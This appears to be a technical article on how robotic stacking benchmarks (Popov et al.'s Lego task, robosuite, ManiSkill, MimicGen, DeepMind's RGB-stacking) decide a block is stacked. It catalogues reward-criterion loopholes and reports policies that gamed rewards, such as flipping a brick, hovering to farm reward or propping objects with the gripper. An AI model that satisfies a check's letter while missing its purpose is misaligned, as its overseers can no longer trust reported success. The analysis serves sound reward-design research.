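# How robot stacking tasks decide that a block is stacked, and which bad placements pass

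## What must a stacking reward check, and why is height not enough?

In robotic stacking, a robot arm picks up one object and leaves it on top of another. Researchers often use it as an exercise in robot learning because it combines reaching, grasping and precise placing, and because a poor grasp can spoil the later placement. Many stacking robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries a movement, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

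The robot learns by improving its policy, a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in readings such as joint angles and block positions and outputs the next movement. Much of the training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm and blocks would move. *robosuite* (2020), the paper behind a simulation framework of the same name, describes a loop in which the policy issues a command, a controller turns it into joint torques, a physics engine computes the resulting motion, and the simulated environment returns new sensor readings and a reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), each turn of the loop covered 50 milliseconds, and an attempt ended after 150 turns, or 7.5 seconds. The policies learned to stack in just under ten million turns, or about 67,000 attempts. That is too many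 for people to watch and mark by hand, so a program has to decide which ones worked.

That program is the success criterion, the test of whether a placement succeeds. Designers can build a reward on it in several ways. A sparse reward gives credit only when the placement meets the criterion, while a shaped reward also gives credit for partial progress. In robosuite's door-opening task, for instance, the sparse reward is 1 if the door is open, and the shaped version adds as much as 0.25 for bringing the arm close to the handle. A staged reward is a shaped reward divided into ordered stages, each with a higher value than the one before. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.125 when the fingers were near the brick, 0.25 when the brick was off the table and 1 when it sat on the other brick.

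The extra stages were added because an arm that moves at random almost never grasps a brick and then stacks it, so with a sparse reward the policy almost never receives a reward to learn from. When both bricks started on the table, policies trained only on the sparse reward made no progress. But each added stage needs its own test, and height's poor reputation as a check comes from one of these intermediate tests.

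### The flipped Lego brick

The task was to pick up a Lego Duplo brick with a simulated arm and press it onto a second brick. Popov and colleagues counted the brick as grasped if it was more than 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could only get that high if the arm was holding it. At least one policy earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over instead. Popov and colleagues list this among several unexpected failures and attribute it to calculating the reward with "the wrong reference point on the brick". They do not say which point they used or how often the flip occurred.

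Most retellings go back to a blog post by DeepMind (2020) on specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. In that version, the reward was for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the policy turned the brick over to raise that face. Krakovna clarified in the discussion under the forum copy of the post, *specification gaming the flip side of ai ingenuity*, that the reward was a fixed amount once the bottom face passed 3 cm, so more height did not earn more reward. In the original paper's formulas, the height threshold applied only to the 0.25 for grasping, while the full reward of 1 depended on a separate test of position. Height was therefore not the whole test for a stack, although a reader of the post could easily think it was.

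The flipped brick never counted as a stack. The policy had learned to collect a smaller reward instead. Rewards were given at every time step, so a policy that flipped the brick by step 30 and then did nothing would collect 0.25 × 120 = 30 over the attempt. A policy that finished a real stack by step 50 would collect about 100 from the stack alone. Flipping earned much less, but it was much easier to discover by chance.

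The height of one point on a body does not determine which way up the body is. Measuring from the brick's centre would have prevented the flip, but height alone would still not show that the brick was stacked. With two 4 cm cubes, the centre of the cube to be stacked is 2 cm above the table at the start and 6 cm above it in a finished stack. It can also be 6 cm above the table when the gripper holds the cube in mid-air, when the cube sits on some other object of the right height, or for an instant after the arm tosses it.

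Krakovna suggests a fuller specification for the Lego task, in which the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue brick. This rules out flipping the brick, but a gripper that holds the brick exactly in place and never opens would still satisfy the specification.

A false accept is a placement that meets the criterion but that a person would not call a stack. Some false accepts are observed exploits, meaning that a trained policy was reported to produce them. The flipped brick is one, though it exploited the grasping test rather than the stacking test. Others are loopholes, which can be found by reading the criterion or calculating what it allows, whether or not any policy has used them.

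The stacking test in the same paper has a loophole of this kind. It measures the displacement *d* between the centre of the first brick and its target position along the axes of the second brick, and requires |*d*ₓ|, |*d*ᵧ| and |*d*_z| each to be below a fixed limit, so the centre must lie inside a small box. The formula does not require the fingers to be open, the bricks to be at rest or the first brick to be the right way up, so a brick passes even if the fingers are holding it inside the box. Popov and colleagues report no policy that relied on this, but their reward gave a policy no reason to let go. Their success rate of 95.5% over 1,000 random starts presumably rests on the same test, so the figure does not show how many of the bricks the arm had released.

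Logic alone can show that a reward has a loophole, but training may never find it, particularly if reaching it is as hard as doing the job properly. An observed exploit proves that training can find the loophole, though only for that robot, that reward and that amount of practice. The absence of a reported exploit is weak evidence that a reward is sound, because researchers usually repair a bad reward and publish the repaired one. Even the most famous case in the field is known from just half a sentence and a video.

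The paper lists two other failures alongside that one. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the policy kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because as the brick was lowered, the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A perfect success criterion would not have prevented either failure, since both came from the rewards given before the brick was stacked.

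### What makes a block stand

To tell which bad placements a criterion passes, we need to know which placements would stay up. A block resting on another stays up if its centre of mass is directly above its area of support, the region where the two touch. Otherwise, gravity tips it over the nearest edge.

When a cube of even density rests on an aligned cube of the same side *s*, it stays put until its centre passes the edge of the lower cube. This tipping limit is an offset of *s*/2, or 2 cm for a 4 cm cube. In two dimensions, the offsets *x* and *y* must both be smaller than *s*/2, so a cube that slides toward a corner can travel farther before it falls, up to *s*/√2 or about 2.8 cm. Turning the upper cube about the vertical doesn't change the limit, because its centre stays above its own bottom face. If the blocks differ in size, the limit is half the width of the lower one. Lego is an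 exception, since the studs can hold a brick that would otherwise tip. Towers of three or more blocks need a further calculation, because each block also carries whatever is above it.

Three kinds of placement are suspect, and a criterion can be strict about one and blind to another.

A precarious placement stands but is easily toppled. A 4 cm cube that overhangs the block below by 1.9 cm is 1 mm short of the tipping point, and a tilt of about 3 degrees tips it over. A centred cube would need a tilt of 45 degrees. Whether the precarious cube counts as stacked is partly a matter of taste, but it is certainly a poor base for another block.

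In a leaning placement, the upper block rests at a tilt, supported by both the lower block and something else. In the simplest case, a long block has one end on the lower block and the other on the table, like a ramp, and may be perfectly steady.

In a merely adjacent placement, the two blocks sit side by side on the table. They are in contact, close together and still, but they are not a stack because neither supports the other.

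### The checks that can replace height

Designers have six main checks to choose from, and real criteria combine several of them.

The most direct check is contact. A simulator can supply a contact flag, a yes-or-no signal that two bodies touch. The flag doesn't show where they touch, so the adjacent blocks and the ramp both set it off. RoboEval's *Manipulation Tasks*, the task list of a benchmark that includes two-armed stacking, adds that the upper block must not touch the table. That rules out both examples on a bare table, but if the low end of the ramp rests on a third object, the placement passes both checks and is still wrong. Human referees can also check which surfaces touch. For a 2019–2020 robotics contest, VEX's *Official Q&A* accepted a tilted cube as stacked after a "paper test" because a sheet of paper would not slide all the way under it, which meant that part of the cube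 was resting on the top surface below. Partial support was enough for that ruling, though people differ on where to draw the line.

A relative-position check compares the positions of the two blocks instead of measuring one block's height from the table. For equal cubes, the upper cube's centre should be one cube-height above the lower cube's centre. This check rejects adjacent blocks, whose centres are level, and it still works if the lower block has moved. It doesn't show what is holding the upper block up.

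The alignment check sets a tolerance, the largest horizontal distance allowed between the blocks' centres. The larger this tolerance is relative to the tipping limit, the more precarious a placement can be and still pass. The right tolerance also depends on the objects' shapes, which is one reason *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) calls a stack of varied objects "surprisingly difficult to define". Alignment alone doesn't show that a block is stacked, because a block held above the other in the gripper can be perfectly aligned.

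The release condition requires that the gripper no longer holds the block, which closes the loophole in the Lego test. Whether a block counts as released depends on how the program defines holding. If holding means a grip between two fingers, a block counts as released even when one open finger is propping it up from the side.

A stillness check requires the block's speed to stay below a limit. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* defines the StackCube task, which combines this check with tests of relative position, alignment and release. The task uses 4 cm cubes, and the upper one must move no faster than about 1 cm per second and turn no faster than 0.5 radians per second (roughly 29 degrees per second). Stillness checks are good at detecting falling blocks. If the gripper releases a rigid cube from rest 5 mm past the tipping limit, and the cube pivots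 without slipping, it breaks the speed limit after about 7 milliseconds, well within one cycle of the loop in the Lego experiments. But a cube released only 0.1 mm past the tipping limit stays under the speed limit for about 0.14 seconds, or nearly three cycles. A ramp, an adjacent block or a block in a steady grip can stay still indefinitely.

A duration check rules out a cube that meets the other conditions only briefly as it topples. The criterion can require those conditions to hold for consecutive turns, or it can count only the state at the end of the attempt. ManiSkill's test does neither and judges a single instant, so a slowly toppling cube can pass, though this loophole is narrow. Waiting does not catch a placement that is wrong but stable, such as the ramp.

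Adding checks also produces false rejects, where the criterion counts a sound stack as a failure. With an alignment tolerance of 5 mm for 4 cm cubes, a cube that sits 1 cm off centre fails, although it wouldn't tip until it was 2 cm off. Simulators cause false rejects as well. According to a comment in the ManiSkill code, simulation on GPUs can be unstable and can report a rather high angular velocity for a cube that is not really rotating. A strict limit on rotation would then fail good stacks, while a loose one leaves slightly more time in which a cube that is starting to topple can pass.

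## What does contact between two blocks prove?

A contact flag takes a simulator almost no extra computation, because the physics engine must already detect which bodies touch to compute the forces between them. But the flag records only a small part of what the engine computes, and it omits most of what a stacking test needs.

### How a simulator decides that two blocks touch

A physics engine gives each body one or more collision shapes, simple solids such as boxes, spheres and cylinders. A block needs one box, while a gripper finger may need several shapes. At every step, the engine discards pairs of shapes that are clearly too far apart and computes the distance between the surfaces of the remaining pairs. If that distance is below a set margin, which may be zero, the engine records a contact. The record holds the point of contact, the direction in which the surfaces push on each other,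 and the size of the gap or overlap between them. The engine then computes forces from these records.

A program sets the contact flag if it finds at least one contact record that pairs a shape of one block with a shape of the other. Two cubes that meet face to face typically produce four records, one near each corner of the shared area, while a cube that touches another with a single corner produces one. The flag is the same in both cases. If the contact margin is 1 mm, two cubes 0.5 mm apart also count as touching.

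The flag has no direction either, so a red cube on a green one gives the same result as a green cube on a red one. It also doesn't show which body carries the weight. For example, a 4 × 4 × 8 cm brick might stand on the table and lean, 30 degrees from upright, against the top edge of a 5 cm cube. If that edge is smooth, the cube carries about 2% of the brick's weight and the table carries the rest. In a finished stack, the lower block carries all of the upper block's weight, but the flag is the same in both cases.

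A designer could test for support by checking the force between the blocks. If the upper block is at rest and the lower block pushes it upward with a force equal to its weight, the lower block is holding it up. The criteria below instead combine the yes-or-no contact flag with other checks.

### The Stack task in robosuite

In robosuite's Stack task, one arm has to put a red cube on a green cube. The documentation for robosuite lists five payments:

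- up to 0.25 for reaching the red cube
- 0.25 for grasping it
- 1 for lifting it
- up to 0.5 for aligning it over the green cube
- 2 for stacking it

The shaped reward groups its five terms into reaching plus grasping, lifting plus aligning, and stacking alone, and uses only the largest of the three totals. A policy can receive at most 0.5 per step for gripping the cube on the table, 1.5 for holding it over the green cube and 2 for stacking it. The sparse reward counts only stacking. By default, robosuite then halves both rewards, so the maximum is 1.

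Stack gives the largest of its rewards, which avoids the gap between rewards that led Popov and colleagues' policy to keep holding the brick. The red cube is still well above the table when it reaches the top of the green one, so the lifting reward can continue until the gripper lets go. The higher stacking reward then replaces it.

The documentation does not define "stacked" or give the height at which a cube counts as lifted. A worked version with plausible numbers shows what this kind of test lets through. Suppose the red cube measures 4 cm and the green cube 5 cm, and a placement succeeds when three conditions hold at the same instant:

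1. The red cube's centre is more than 4 cm above the table.
2. The red cube touches the green cube.
3. The gripper is not grasping the red cube, where a grasp means that both fingers touch it.

These numbers and conditions are assumptions, so the loopholes calculated from them apply to robosuite's own task only as far as its code matches.

### Five doubtful placements

When the cubes stand side by side on the table, they touch, but the height condition rejects them because the red cube's centre is only 2 cm above the table.

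Tilting the red cube against the green one raises its centre, but not enough to meet the height condition. The centre of a 4 cm cube is 2.8 cm above the table when the cube stands on one edge, and only 3.5 cm even when it stands on one corner. The height condition therefore rejects every placement in which the red cube touches the table, so the criterion needs no separate check for table contact. That check can be omitted only because the object is a small cube. The leaning brick described earlier has its centre about 4.5 cm above the table, so it would pass with 98% of its weight on the table.

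The third placement starts with the red cube in the air. The arm presses it against the side of the green cube with one finger and moves the other finger away. Friction then acts on both sides of the red cube. If the friction coefficient is 1 everywhere, which is robosuite's default for the table, the finger has to push with a force of only half the cube's weight to keep it from slipping. A green cube of the same material is heavy enough to stay where it is. The red cube is high enough, it touches the green cube, and only one finger touches it, so the placement passes as long as the finger stays there.

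In the fourth case, the red cube lies flat on the green one but hangs over its edge. The tipping limit is 2.5 cm, half the width of the green cube, so the red cube still stands at an offset of 2.4 cm. The criterion accepts this placement because none of its three conditions concerns alignment.

The last case is a red cube that slides down the side of the green one. If it falls from rest with its bottom face level with the green cube's top, its centre takes about 0.08 seconds to drop from 7 cm to 4 cm. By default, robosuite runs 20 control steps per second, one every 0.05 seconds, so the success check runs at least once during that drop. If the two cubes are touching at that moment, the placement counts as a success.

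In a proper stack, the red cube's centre is 7 cm above the table, 5 cm for the green cube plus 2 cm for half of its own height. The criterion requires only 4 cm, which is 3 cm lower, so the pinned cube and the falling one both pass. If the red cube instead stands on a third block, 4 cm high and right beside the green cube, its centre is 6 cm up and its side touches the top centimetre of the green cube's side, so the criterion would count it as stacked on the green cube.

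Requiring a height close to 7 cm would remove most of this slack. Lee and colleagues allow a vertical error of 1 cm in their training reward. The low threshold may still be useful if it also triggers the lifting reward, because the policy then has to raise the cube by only 2 cm to earn that reward, which makes lifting easier to discover by chance. Using a separate height for each stage would avoid this trade-off, but it would not exclude the overhanging cube, which is already at the right height.

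### How little alignment can pay

The shaped reward in robosuite includes alignment only as part of the reward for lifting. Once the cube counts as stacked, the reward is 2 whether the cube is centred or about to tip.

The payment for alignment may also be too flat to teach much precision. The documentation gives its range, from 0 to 0.5, but not its formula. One formula that fits is 0.5 × (1 − tanh *d*), where *d* is the horizontal distance between the centres in metres. The function tanh is almost equal to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 for large ones. Since distances on a table are small fractions of a metre, the payment hardly changes:

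| Horizontal offset | 0.5 × (1 − tanh *d*) | 0.5 × (1 − tanh 10*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 cm | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.488 | 0.378 |
| 10 cm | 0.450 | 0.119 |
| 30 cm | 0.354 | 0.002 |

With the first formula, moving a lifted cube from the tipping limit to the exact centre raises the total reward from about 1.488 to 1.5, less than 1%. The formula in the last column multiplies the distance by ten before taking tanh. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) prints code for FrankaCubeStack, an NVIDIA stacking task, that also multiplies by ten but measures the distance in three dimensions. The factor of ten raises the reward for correcting a 10 cm error from 0.05 to 0.38.

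The stacking reward still discourages offsets beyond the tipping limit, because a cube that falls off no longer earns it. But it does little to encourage a safety margin within that limit unless the policy's movements are imprecise.

### When a momentary pass is enough

A criterion that checks only a single instant will accept many failed placements while the cube is still falling off. Suppose the arm releases the red cube just above the green one, with their sides parallel. The red cube lands at least partly on the green one if their centres are within 4.5 cm of each other along both horizontal axes, an area of 81 cm². It stays up only if they are within 2.5 cm along both axes, an area of 25 cm². If the releases were spread evenly over the larger area, only about 31% of the cubes would stay up. Nearly all the others would pass for at least one step before falling off. For example, a cube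 released 5 mm beyond the tipping limit has tilted by only about 25 degrees after a tenth of a second. Its centre is still 6.6 cm above the table and it is touching the green cube, so the criterion has already accepted it at least twice.

How much this matters depends on when the episode, a single attempt at the task, ends. In robosuite, an episode lasts a fixed number of steps, 1,000 by default. A robot that dropped the cube past the green one would earn a reward of 2 for only a step or two before the cube landed on the table, while a robot that finished a stack at step 100 would earn 2 on each of the remaining 900 steps. Even holding the cube in the air would earn far more in total than dropping it.

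If the episode ends at the first success and the reward is sparse, the falling cube and the lasting stack each receive a single reward of 2. Training then doesn't favor the stack, and the falling cube may well be easier to produce. Any success rate that counts an attempt as soon as it passes once also fails to distinguish the two, however the policy was trained.

Ending the episode early causes a different problem with the shaped reward. Holding the cube over the green one for two steps gives a total reward of nearly 3, while stacking it and ending the episode gives 2, so the robot maximizes its reward by never letting go.

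*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) describes a similar exploit in robosuite. The researchers trained a policy to pick up a cube and raise it to a target height. An early version of the reward depended on the cube's current height, and the policy learned to hover partway up, collecting reward at every step without finishing. They changed the reward function to give reward only when the cube rose above its previous highest point in that attempt. Because the policy exploited a lifting reward that the researchers had written themselves, this example does not show that Stack's success criterion has been exploited.

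A duration check could require the placement to pass for ten consecutive steps after release, which takes about half a second at the default control rate. This would reject the cubes that brush past and nearly all of those that topple. Even a cube released 0.1 mm beyond the tipping limit would have tilted by almost 60 degrees after 0.35 seconds. An overhanging cube just inside the limit would still pass.

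Nouri and colleagues applied similar reasoning to their grasping test. To count as grasped, the cube had to touch both finger pads, rise by more than 5 mm at least three steps after the gripper closed, and stay raised for two consecutive steps. Requiring the lift excludes cases where the pads touch the cube without gripping it.

### Requiring that the block touch nothing else

Some designers make the contact flag more informative by also listing what the upper block must not touch. In *Learning by Playing* (2018), the robot had to stack a block on a slightly larger object and received a reward of 1 if the block touched only other objects, not the robot or the ground. *Learning from Guided Play* (2023) similarly required a blue block to touch a green block but not the tray or the gripper.

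If a block at rest touches only one other body, that body must be carrying all of its weight, because something has to hold the block up. Exclusive contact therefore proves much more than contact alone. The argument fails if the block is moving, because a falling block has no support. The table below compares this check with the three-part criterion for the same two cubes.

| Placement of the red cube | Height, contact and no grasp | Contact with the green cube only |
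|---|---|---|
| Beside the green cube, on the table | Fails | Fails |
| Tilted against it, touching the table | Fails | Fails |
| Pinned to its side by one finger | Passes | Fails |
| Flat on top, overhanging by 2.4 cm | Passes | Passes |
| Sliding down its side in a fall | Passes briefly | Passes briefly |

Exclusive contact is slightly worse at rejecting the falling cube because it sets no minimum height. The cube can pass until it hits the table, which takes about 0.10 seconds instead of 0.08. A stillness check like the one in ManiSkill would reject it during most of the fall.

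Which placements pass also depends on which contacts the check forbids. RoboEval requires that neither gripper hold either block, which is weaker than requiring that neither gripper touch the upper one. If its code recognises a hold only when both fingers make contact, an upper block pinned in place by a single finger could still pass. RoboEval also requires the bottom block to touch the table, so two blocks that touch each other but are held in the air by the arms would fail.

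As worded in *Learning by Playing*, the reward allows the block to touch any other object, so a block that bridges two objects or rests on the wrong one also earns it. This matters only when the scene has at least three objects.

When a task forbids contact with the gripper, the policy must learn to release the block cleanly. *Learning from Guided Play* helped its reward-trained policies learn this by rewarding them for opening the gripper and moving it away once the block was stacked.

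### Adding a third cube

MimicGen makes large sets of robot demonstrations from a few human ones. It cuts each human demonstration into segments and recombines them for new object positions. One of its tasks, StackThree, extends robosuite's Stack to three cubes and uses only a sparse reward.

MimicGen's *Data Generation for Custom Environments* explains the task, in which the arm grasps cube A, places it on cube B, grasps cube C and places that on A. To find where the first placement ends in a human demonstration, the program uses part of the task's success criterion to check whether A is stacked on B. It cuts the demonstration where the result first changes from "no" to "yes" and ignores any later change. If A passed for an instant before the person had properly placed it, the cut would therefore come too early. Users who don't trust the automatic test can mark the boundaries by hand.

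The third cube also makes false successes less likely, provided the final success criterion checks both placements at the end. By then the arm has had to leave A, fetch C and bring it back, so a finger can't have been pinning A against B the whole time. If A had only brushed past B, it would be lying on the table. Placing C takes long enough to serve as a duration check on A, so a separate one doesn't have to be programmed.

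C is the last cube placed, so no later placement tests whether it is secure. If its test has the same three conditions as before, C can still pass while falling, overhanging or held by one finger. To find out whether C is secure, a person would have to wait and see if it stays in place, or ask the robot to place a fourth cube on top of it.

*MimicGen* reports a 91% success rate on a version of StackThree with widely varied starting positions. The policy was trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to copy the movements in the demonstrations. It may drop a cube and pass by accident, but its training doesn't reward it for finding easier ways to satisfy the criterion. Reinforcement learning does, so the 91% is weak evidence that the criterion would reject bad placements by a policy trained that way. The demonstrations could also contain false accepts. If the program keeps generated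 attempts because they pass the success criterion, a cube that passes for an instant and then falls becomes an example for the policy to copy.

None of these works reports a trained policy that passed Stack's success criterion with a pinned, overhanging or falling cube, and some of these loopholes may be hard for a policy to find. Pinning a cube with one finger takes careful control, and in a fixed-length episode it earns no more reward than a proper stack. A policy is more likely to pass with a falling cube, because it will drop cubes past the edge while it is still learning. Recording whether each cube was still in place one second after it first passed would show how often falling cubes were counted as stacked.

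## How did DeepMind's RGB-stacking define a stack, and what did its robots do?

It is easy to judge whether a cube is stacked because a cube has the same height whichever face it lands on. RGB-stacking, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues built at DeepMind, instead uses 152 3D-printed objects made by deforming a cube, for example by giving it a polygonal cross-section, narrowing one side, slanting it or stretching it. Some of the objects roll, some have only a sloping face to build on, and the gripper can grasp some from only a few directions.

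A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper works above a basket with a 25 cm square floor and sloping sides. The basket holds a red, a green and a blue object. The arm has 20 seconds, or 400 control steps, to put the red object on the blue one, and the green one is an obstacle. The final policies receive camera images and readings from the arm and gripper, but not the positions of the objects.

Five fixed sets of objects, known as triplets, serve as the test:

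- **Triplet 1:** the red object has slanted sides, so the gripper must close on it at the right angle. The blue one has a small top and can roll.
- **Triplet 2:** the blue object has sloping sides, and the arm may have to tip it over first, using the red object as a tool.
- **Triplet 3:** the red object is 15 cm long and must balance on a slanted blue one.
- **Triplet 4:** both objects are rectangular blocks, and the main difficulty is lining up their centres.
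- **Triplet 5:** the red object has ten faces, is nearly a cylinder and easily rolls off.

### Three definitions of the same stack

Lee and colleagues used one success criterion on the real robots, another in simulation, and a third in the reward that trained their first policies.

| Check | Real robots | Simulation | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance between centres | Under 3 cm | Up to 5 cm | Up to 3 cm |
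| Height of red centre above blue centre | More than 2.5 cm | At least 2 cm | 3 to 5 cm |
| Contact | Not checked | Red touches blue, but not the robot or basket | Not checked |
| Gripper | Open | No separate check | Well above the red object, for full reward |

The criteria differ mainly because the real robots had less information. On a real robot, three cameras watch the basket. A program finds the largest patch of each colour in each image and combines the views to estimate each object's centre. This gives three positions but no orientations, and it cannot detect contact. The real criterion therefore relies on a fairly narrow cylinder above the blue object and on the gripper's motor reading, which must be below 30 on a scale from 0 (fully open) to 255 (fully closed).

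The cylinder has no upper limit, so that tall objects can pass. If the 15 cm object from Triplet 3 stands on end on a 4 cm cube, its centre is 9.5 cm above the cube's centre, and the placement still counts as a stack.

In simulation, contact flags can rule out support from the robot or the basket, so Lee and colleagues could drop the check on the gripper's opening and let the red object sit up to 5 cm off centre.

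The third definition allows the narrowest range of heights. The centre of the red object must be 4 cm above the centre of the blue one, give or take 1 cm, which suits two 4 cm cubes but would reject the long object standing on end. In a comment in the code it later released, DeepMind warns that for less symmetrical objects the test restricts which orientations count.

### The staged reward

The third definition is part of a reward with five stages: grasping, lifting, hovering, stacking and leaving. At every step, the program takes the score of the most advanced stage that scores above 0.1, adds 1 for each earlier stage, and divides the total by 5. The reward is therefore up to 0.2 for a firm grasp, up to 0.4 for a lift, up to 0.6 for hovering over the blue object, and 0.8 for a stack. The last 0.2 depends on the gripper moving away, and the full reward requires the point between the fingertips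 to be 7 to 13 cm above the centre of the red object.

Like robosuite's shaped reward, this one has no gap before the stacking stage. The hovering stage rewards the robot for bringing the object all the way down to a point 4 cm above the blue object's centre, exactly where the centre of a stacked 4 cm cube ends up.

The published formula for the stacking stage contains a mistake. Lee and colleagues' text says that the red cube's height minus the blue cube's must be within 1 cm of 4 cm. Their formula adds 4 cm to this difference instead of subtracting it, and rejects any result above 1 cm. A correct stack gives 4 + 4 = 8 cm and earns no reward, while a red cube directly underneath the blue one gives −4 + 4 = 0 cm and passes. The trained policies put red on blue, so the training program almost certainly didn't use the formula as printed.

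The released code subtracts the 4 cm and takes the absolute value, so it rejects a red object that is too low as well as one that is too high. Correcting only the sign would have rejected only an object that is too high. Unlike the printed formula, the code also gives no reward for the stacking stage while the gripper registers an inward grasp, meaning that the fingers are closed and pressing on something. A policy that lowers the object into place and keeps gripping it receives 0.8 per step under the paper's formula but at most 0.6 under the code. Under the code, opening the fingers immediately increases the reward.

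The code supports the corrected reading of the height test. However, the environment was rewritten to remove DeepMind's internal software, so the code does not prove that the original training program had the grasp condition.

### Why success waits for the end

Lee and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the objects are stacked when the 20 seconds run out. They chose this rule to exclude attempts where the red object is briefly above the blue one and then falls off.

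The rule still applies to a single instant, the final step of the attempt, but the policy doesn't control when that step comes. If a falling object meets the criterion for a tenth of a second at a random point in the attempt, the chance that it does so at the final step is about 1 in 200. Timing a drop on purpose would also be difficult, because the policy's inputs don't include a clock.

For most successes, the rule also checks duration. Lee and colleagues report the sparse reward their comparison controllers collected, at one unit for each step with a stack in place. People steering the simulated arm with game pads succeeded on Triplet 1 in 37% of attempts and collected an average of 23 units per attempt. That comes to at most 62 steps per success, or about 3 seconds. A hand-written control program on the real robot succeeded on Triplet 4 in 85% of attempts and collected an average of 152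 units per attempt, or at most about 9 seconds per success. These are upper limits because failed attempts may have contributed some of the reward.

The length of the check depends on when the arm finishes, though. A stack completed at 8 seconds has to stay up for 12 more, while one completed at 19.9 seconds needs only another tenth of a second. The real-robot task in *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) instead requires a Rubik's cube to stay stable on a blue block throughout an observation period that starts after the gripper lets go.

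Waiting also does not rule out a block that the arm is still supporting. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark with a four-block tower task, explains that it observes the scene after release to distinguish a supported placement from a block that the robot still holds. In RGB-stacking, the real-robot criterion relies on the gripper reading to make that distinction.

### A ramp that passes on the real robot

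The real-robot criterion cannot detect what the red object is resting on. The following calculation shows how a leaning bar could count as stacked, though no source reports a policy that exploited this.

A red bar like the one in Triplet 3, 15 cm long and assumed to be 2 cm thick, could lean on a blue object that is a plain 4 cm cube. One end of the bar would be on the basket floor, and its underside would rest on the cube's top edge at 32 degrees from horizontal.

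1. The bar's centre is 7.5 × sin 32° + 1 × cos 32° ≈ 4.8 cm above the floor. The cube's centre is at 2 cm, so the difference is 2.8 cm.
2. Measured along the floor from the bar's lower end, the bar's centre is at 7.5 × cos 32° − 1 × sin 32° ≈ 5.8 cm.
3. The near side of the cube is at 4 / tan 32° ≈ 6.4 cm, which puts the cube's centre at 8.4 cm. The two centres are therefore 2.6 cm apart horizontally.

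Both distances satisfy the real-robot criterion, so the ramp counts as a stack if the gripper is open. The bar won't slide if the friction coefficient is at least about 0.6 at both the floor and the cube. Lee and colleagues set the friction of their simulated objects to about 1 but give no figure for the printed ones, which may be slipperier.

The ramp fails the simulation criterion because the bar touches the basket. It also fails the training reward's requirement of a height difference of at least 3 cm, but only by 2 mm. At 35 degrees, the bar's centre would be 3.1 cm above the cube's and 2.1 cm to the side, and the ramp would pass the stacking stage too. The bar would then need a friction coefficient of about 0.65 to stay in place, and its centre would be less than 2 mm short of the point where it tips up onto the cube.

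On a real robot, errors in the position estimates matter as much as these margins. The hovering stage has a 1 cm tolerance for tracking noise, but the ramp at 32 degrees clears the height threshold by only 3 mm, so the same ramp could pass at one step and fail at the next.

All three definitions also accept a placement that depends on the green object for support. Suppose that 4 cm green and blue cubes stand side by side, touching, and a 4 cm red cube lies across both with its centre 2.8 cm horizontally from the blue one's. The red cube's centre is above the green cube, so it would fall if someone removed the green cube but stay in place if someone removed the blue one. It still counts as stacked on blue, because it is at the right height, within every alignment tolerance, and in contact with the blue cube, and none of the definitions mentions the green object.

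### How often the robots succeeded

Lee and colleagues trained their policies in three steps. First, they used the staged reward to train expert policies in simulation, giving them the exact position and orientation of every object. They then trained a second policy to imitate the experts using only camera images and arm readings. Finally, they ran a policy of this second kind on real robots for 85,213 attempts, of which 58,979 succeeded, and trained an improved policy on the recordings. This last step used a sparse reward based on the real-robot criterion. The improved policy learned to copy the recorded actions, with more weight given to those estimated to lead to more reward.

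| Controller | Criterion | Triplet 1 | Triplet 2 | Triplet 3 | Triplet 4 | Triplet 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with game pads, simulated arm | Simulation | 37% | 36% | 35% | 59% | 66% | 47% |
| Hand-written program, real arm | Real robots | 36% | 23% | 34% | 85% | 78% | 51% |
| Imitating policies, simulated arm | Simulation | 75% | 46% | 81% | 72% | 85% | 72% |
| Imitating policies, real arm | Real robots | 73% | 49% | 61% | 85% | 72% | 68% |
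| Improved policies, real arm | Real robots | 87% | 68% | 75% | 88% | 89% | 82% |

The two rows for the imitating policies describe the same four policies. Their mean is 4 points lower on the real arm, but this small drop does not show that they transferred easily from simulation, because the two scores use different criteria and the results for single triplets changed more. Triplet 3 lost 20 points and Triplet 4 gained 13. Some of this must come from physics, since simulated objects slide off each other differently from real ones, but how much comes from the change of criterion is unknown.

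In the standard setup, a policy could only command the gripper to open or close. When Lee and colleagues allowed intermediate commands, the mean success rate was still 66% in simulation but only 21% on the real robots. They treat this as a failure to transfer, but part of the gap may come from the difference in scoring. In simulation, a policy passes as soon as the gripper no longer touches the red object, so opening the fingers slightly is enough. On the real robots, the same sound stack fails until the fingers are almost fully open. The policies may also have gripped real objects badly, and the published rates cannot separate the two explanations. Rescoring the recorded attempts without the gripper condition would separate them.

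### The gripper that stayed

Because success rates do not show how a policy succeeds, Lee and colleagues also watched their best one at work, the improved policy trained on real data with the sparse reward. They deliberately moved the objects into awkward positions, and describe their observations as anecdotal.

Much of the policy's behaviour was what the researchers had hoped for. With Triplet 1, it closed the gripper only after lining it up with the parallel faces. With Triplet 3, it centred the long object even after the researchers had forced an off-centre grip. With Triplet 2, it could tip the blue object over by pushing it against the basket's slope, but only if the object already lay in a suitable direction. Otherwise, it tried to stack on the object's sloping face and failed.

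In triplet 5, the red object could roll, and the arm often stayed close to it after placing it. When the blue object was on a slope, no stack could stand by itself, and the policy sometimes supported the red object with the gripper until time ran out.

A person would not call that a stack, but Lee and colleagues do not report whether these attempts scored as successes. If the fingers were closed around the object, the gripper reading would have made the attempt fail. If the gripper was open and one finger or the palm was propping the object up, the attempt could have passed. The observed behaviour therefore matches a loophole in the criterion, but the robots exploited that loophole only if the gripper was open enough for the attempt to score.

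The rewards may explain the habit of propping objects up. The real robots receive a reward of 1 per step for a propped object with an open gripper, the same as for an object standing alone. Moving the arm away can never increase the reward, and if the object then rolls off, the reward drops to 0.

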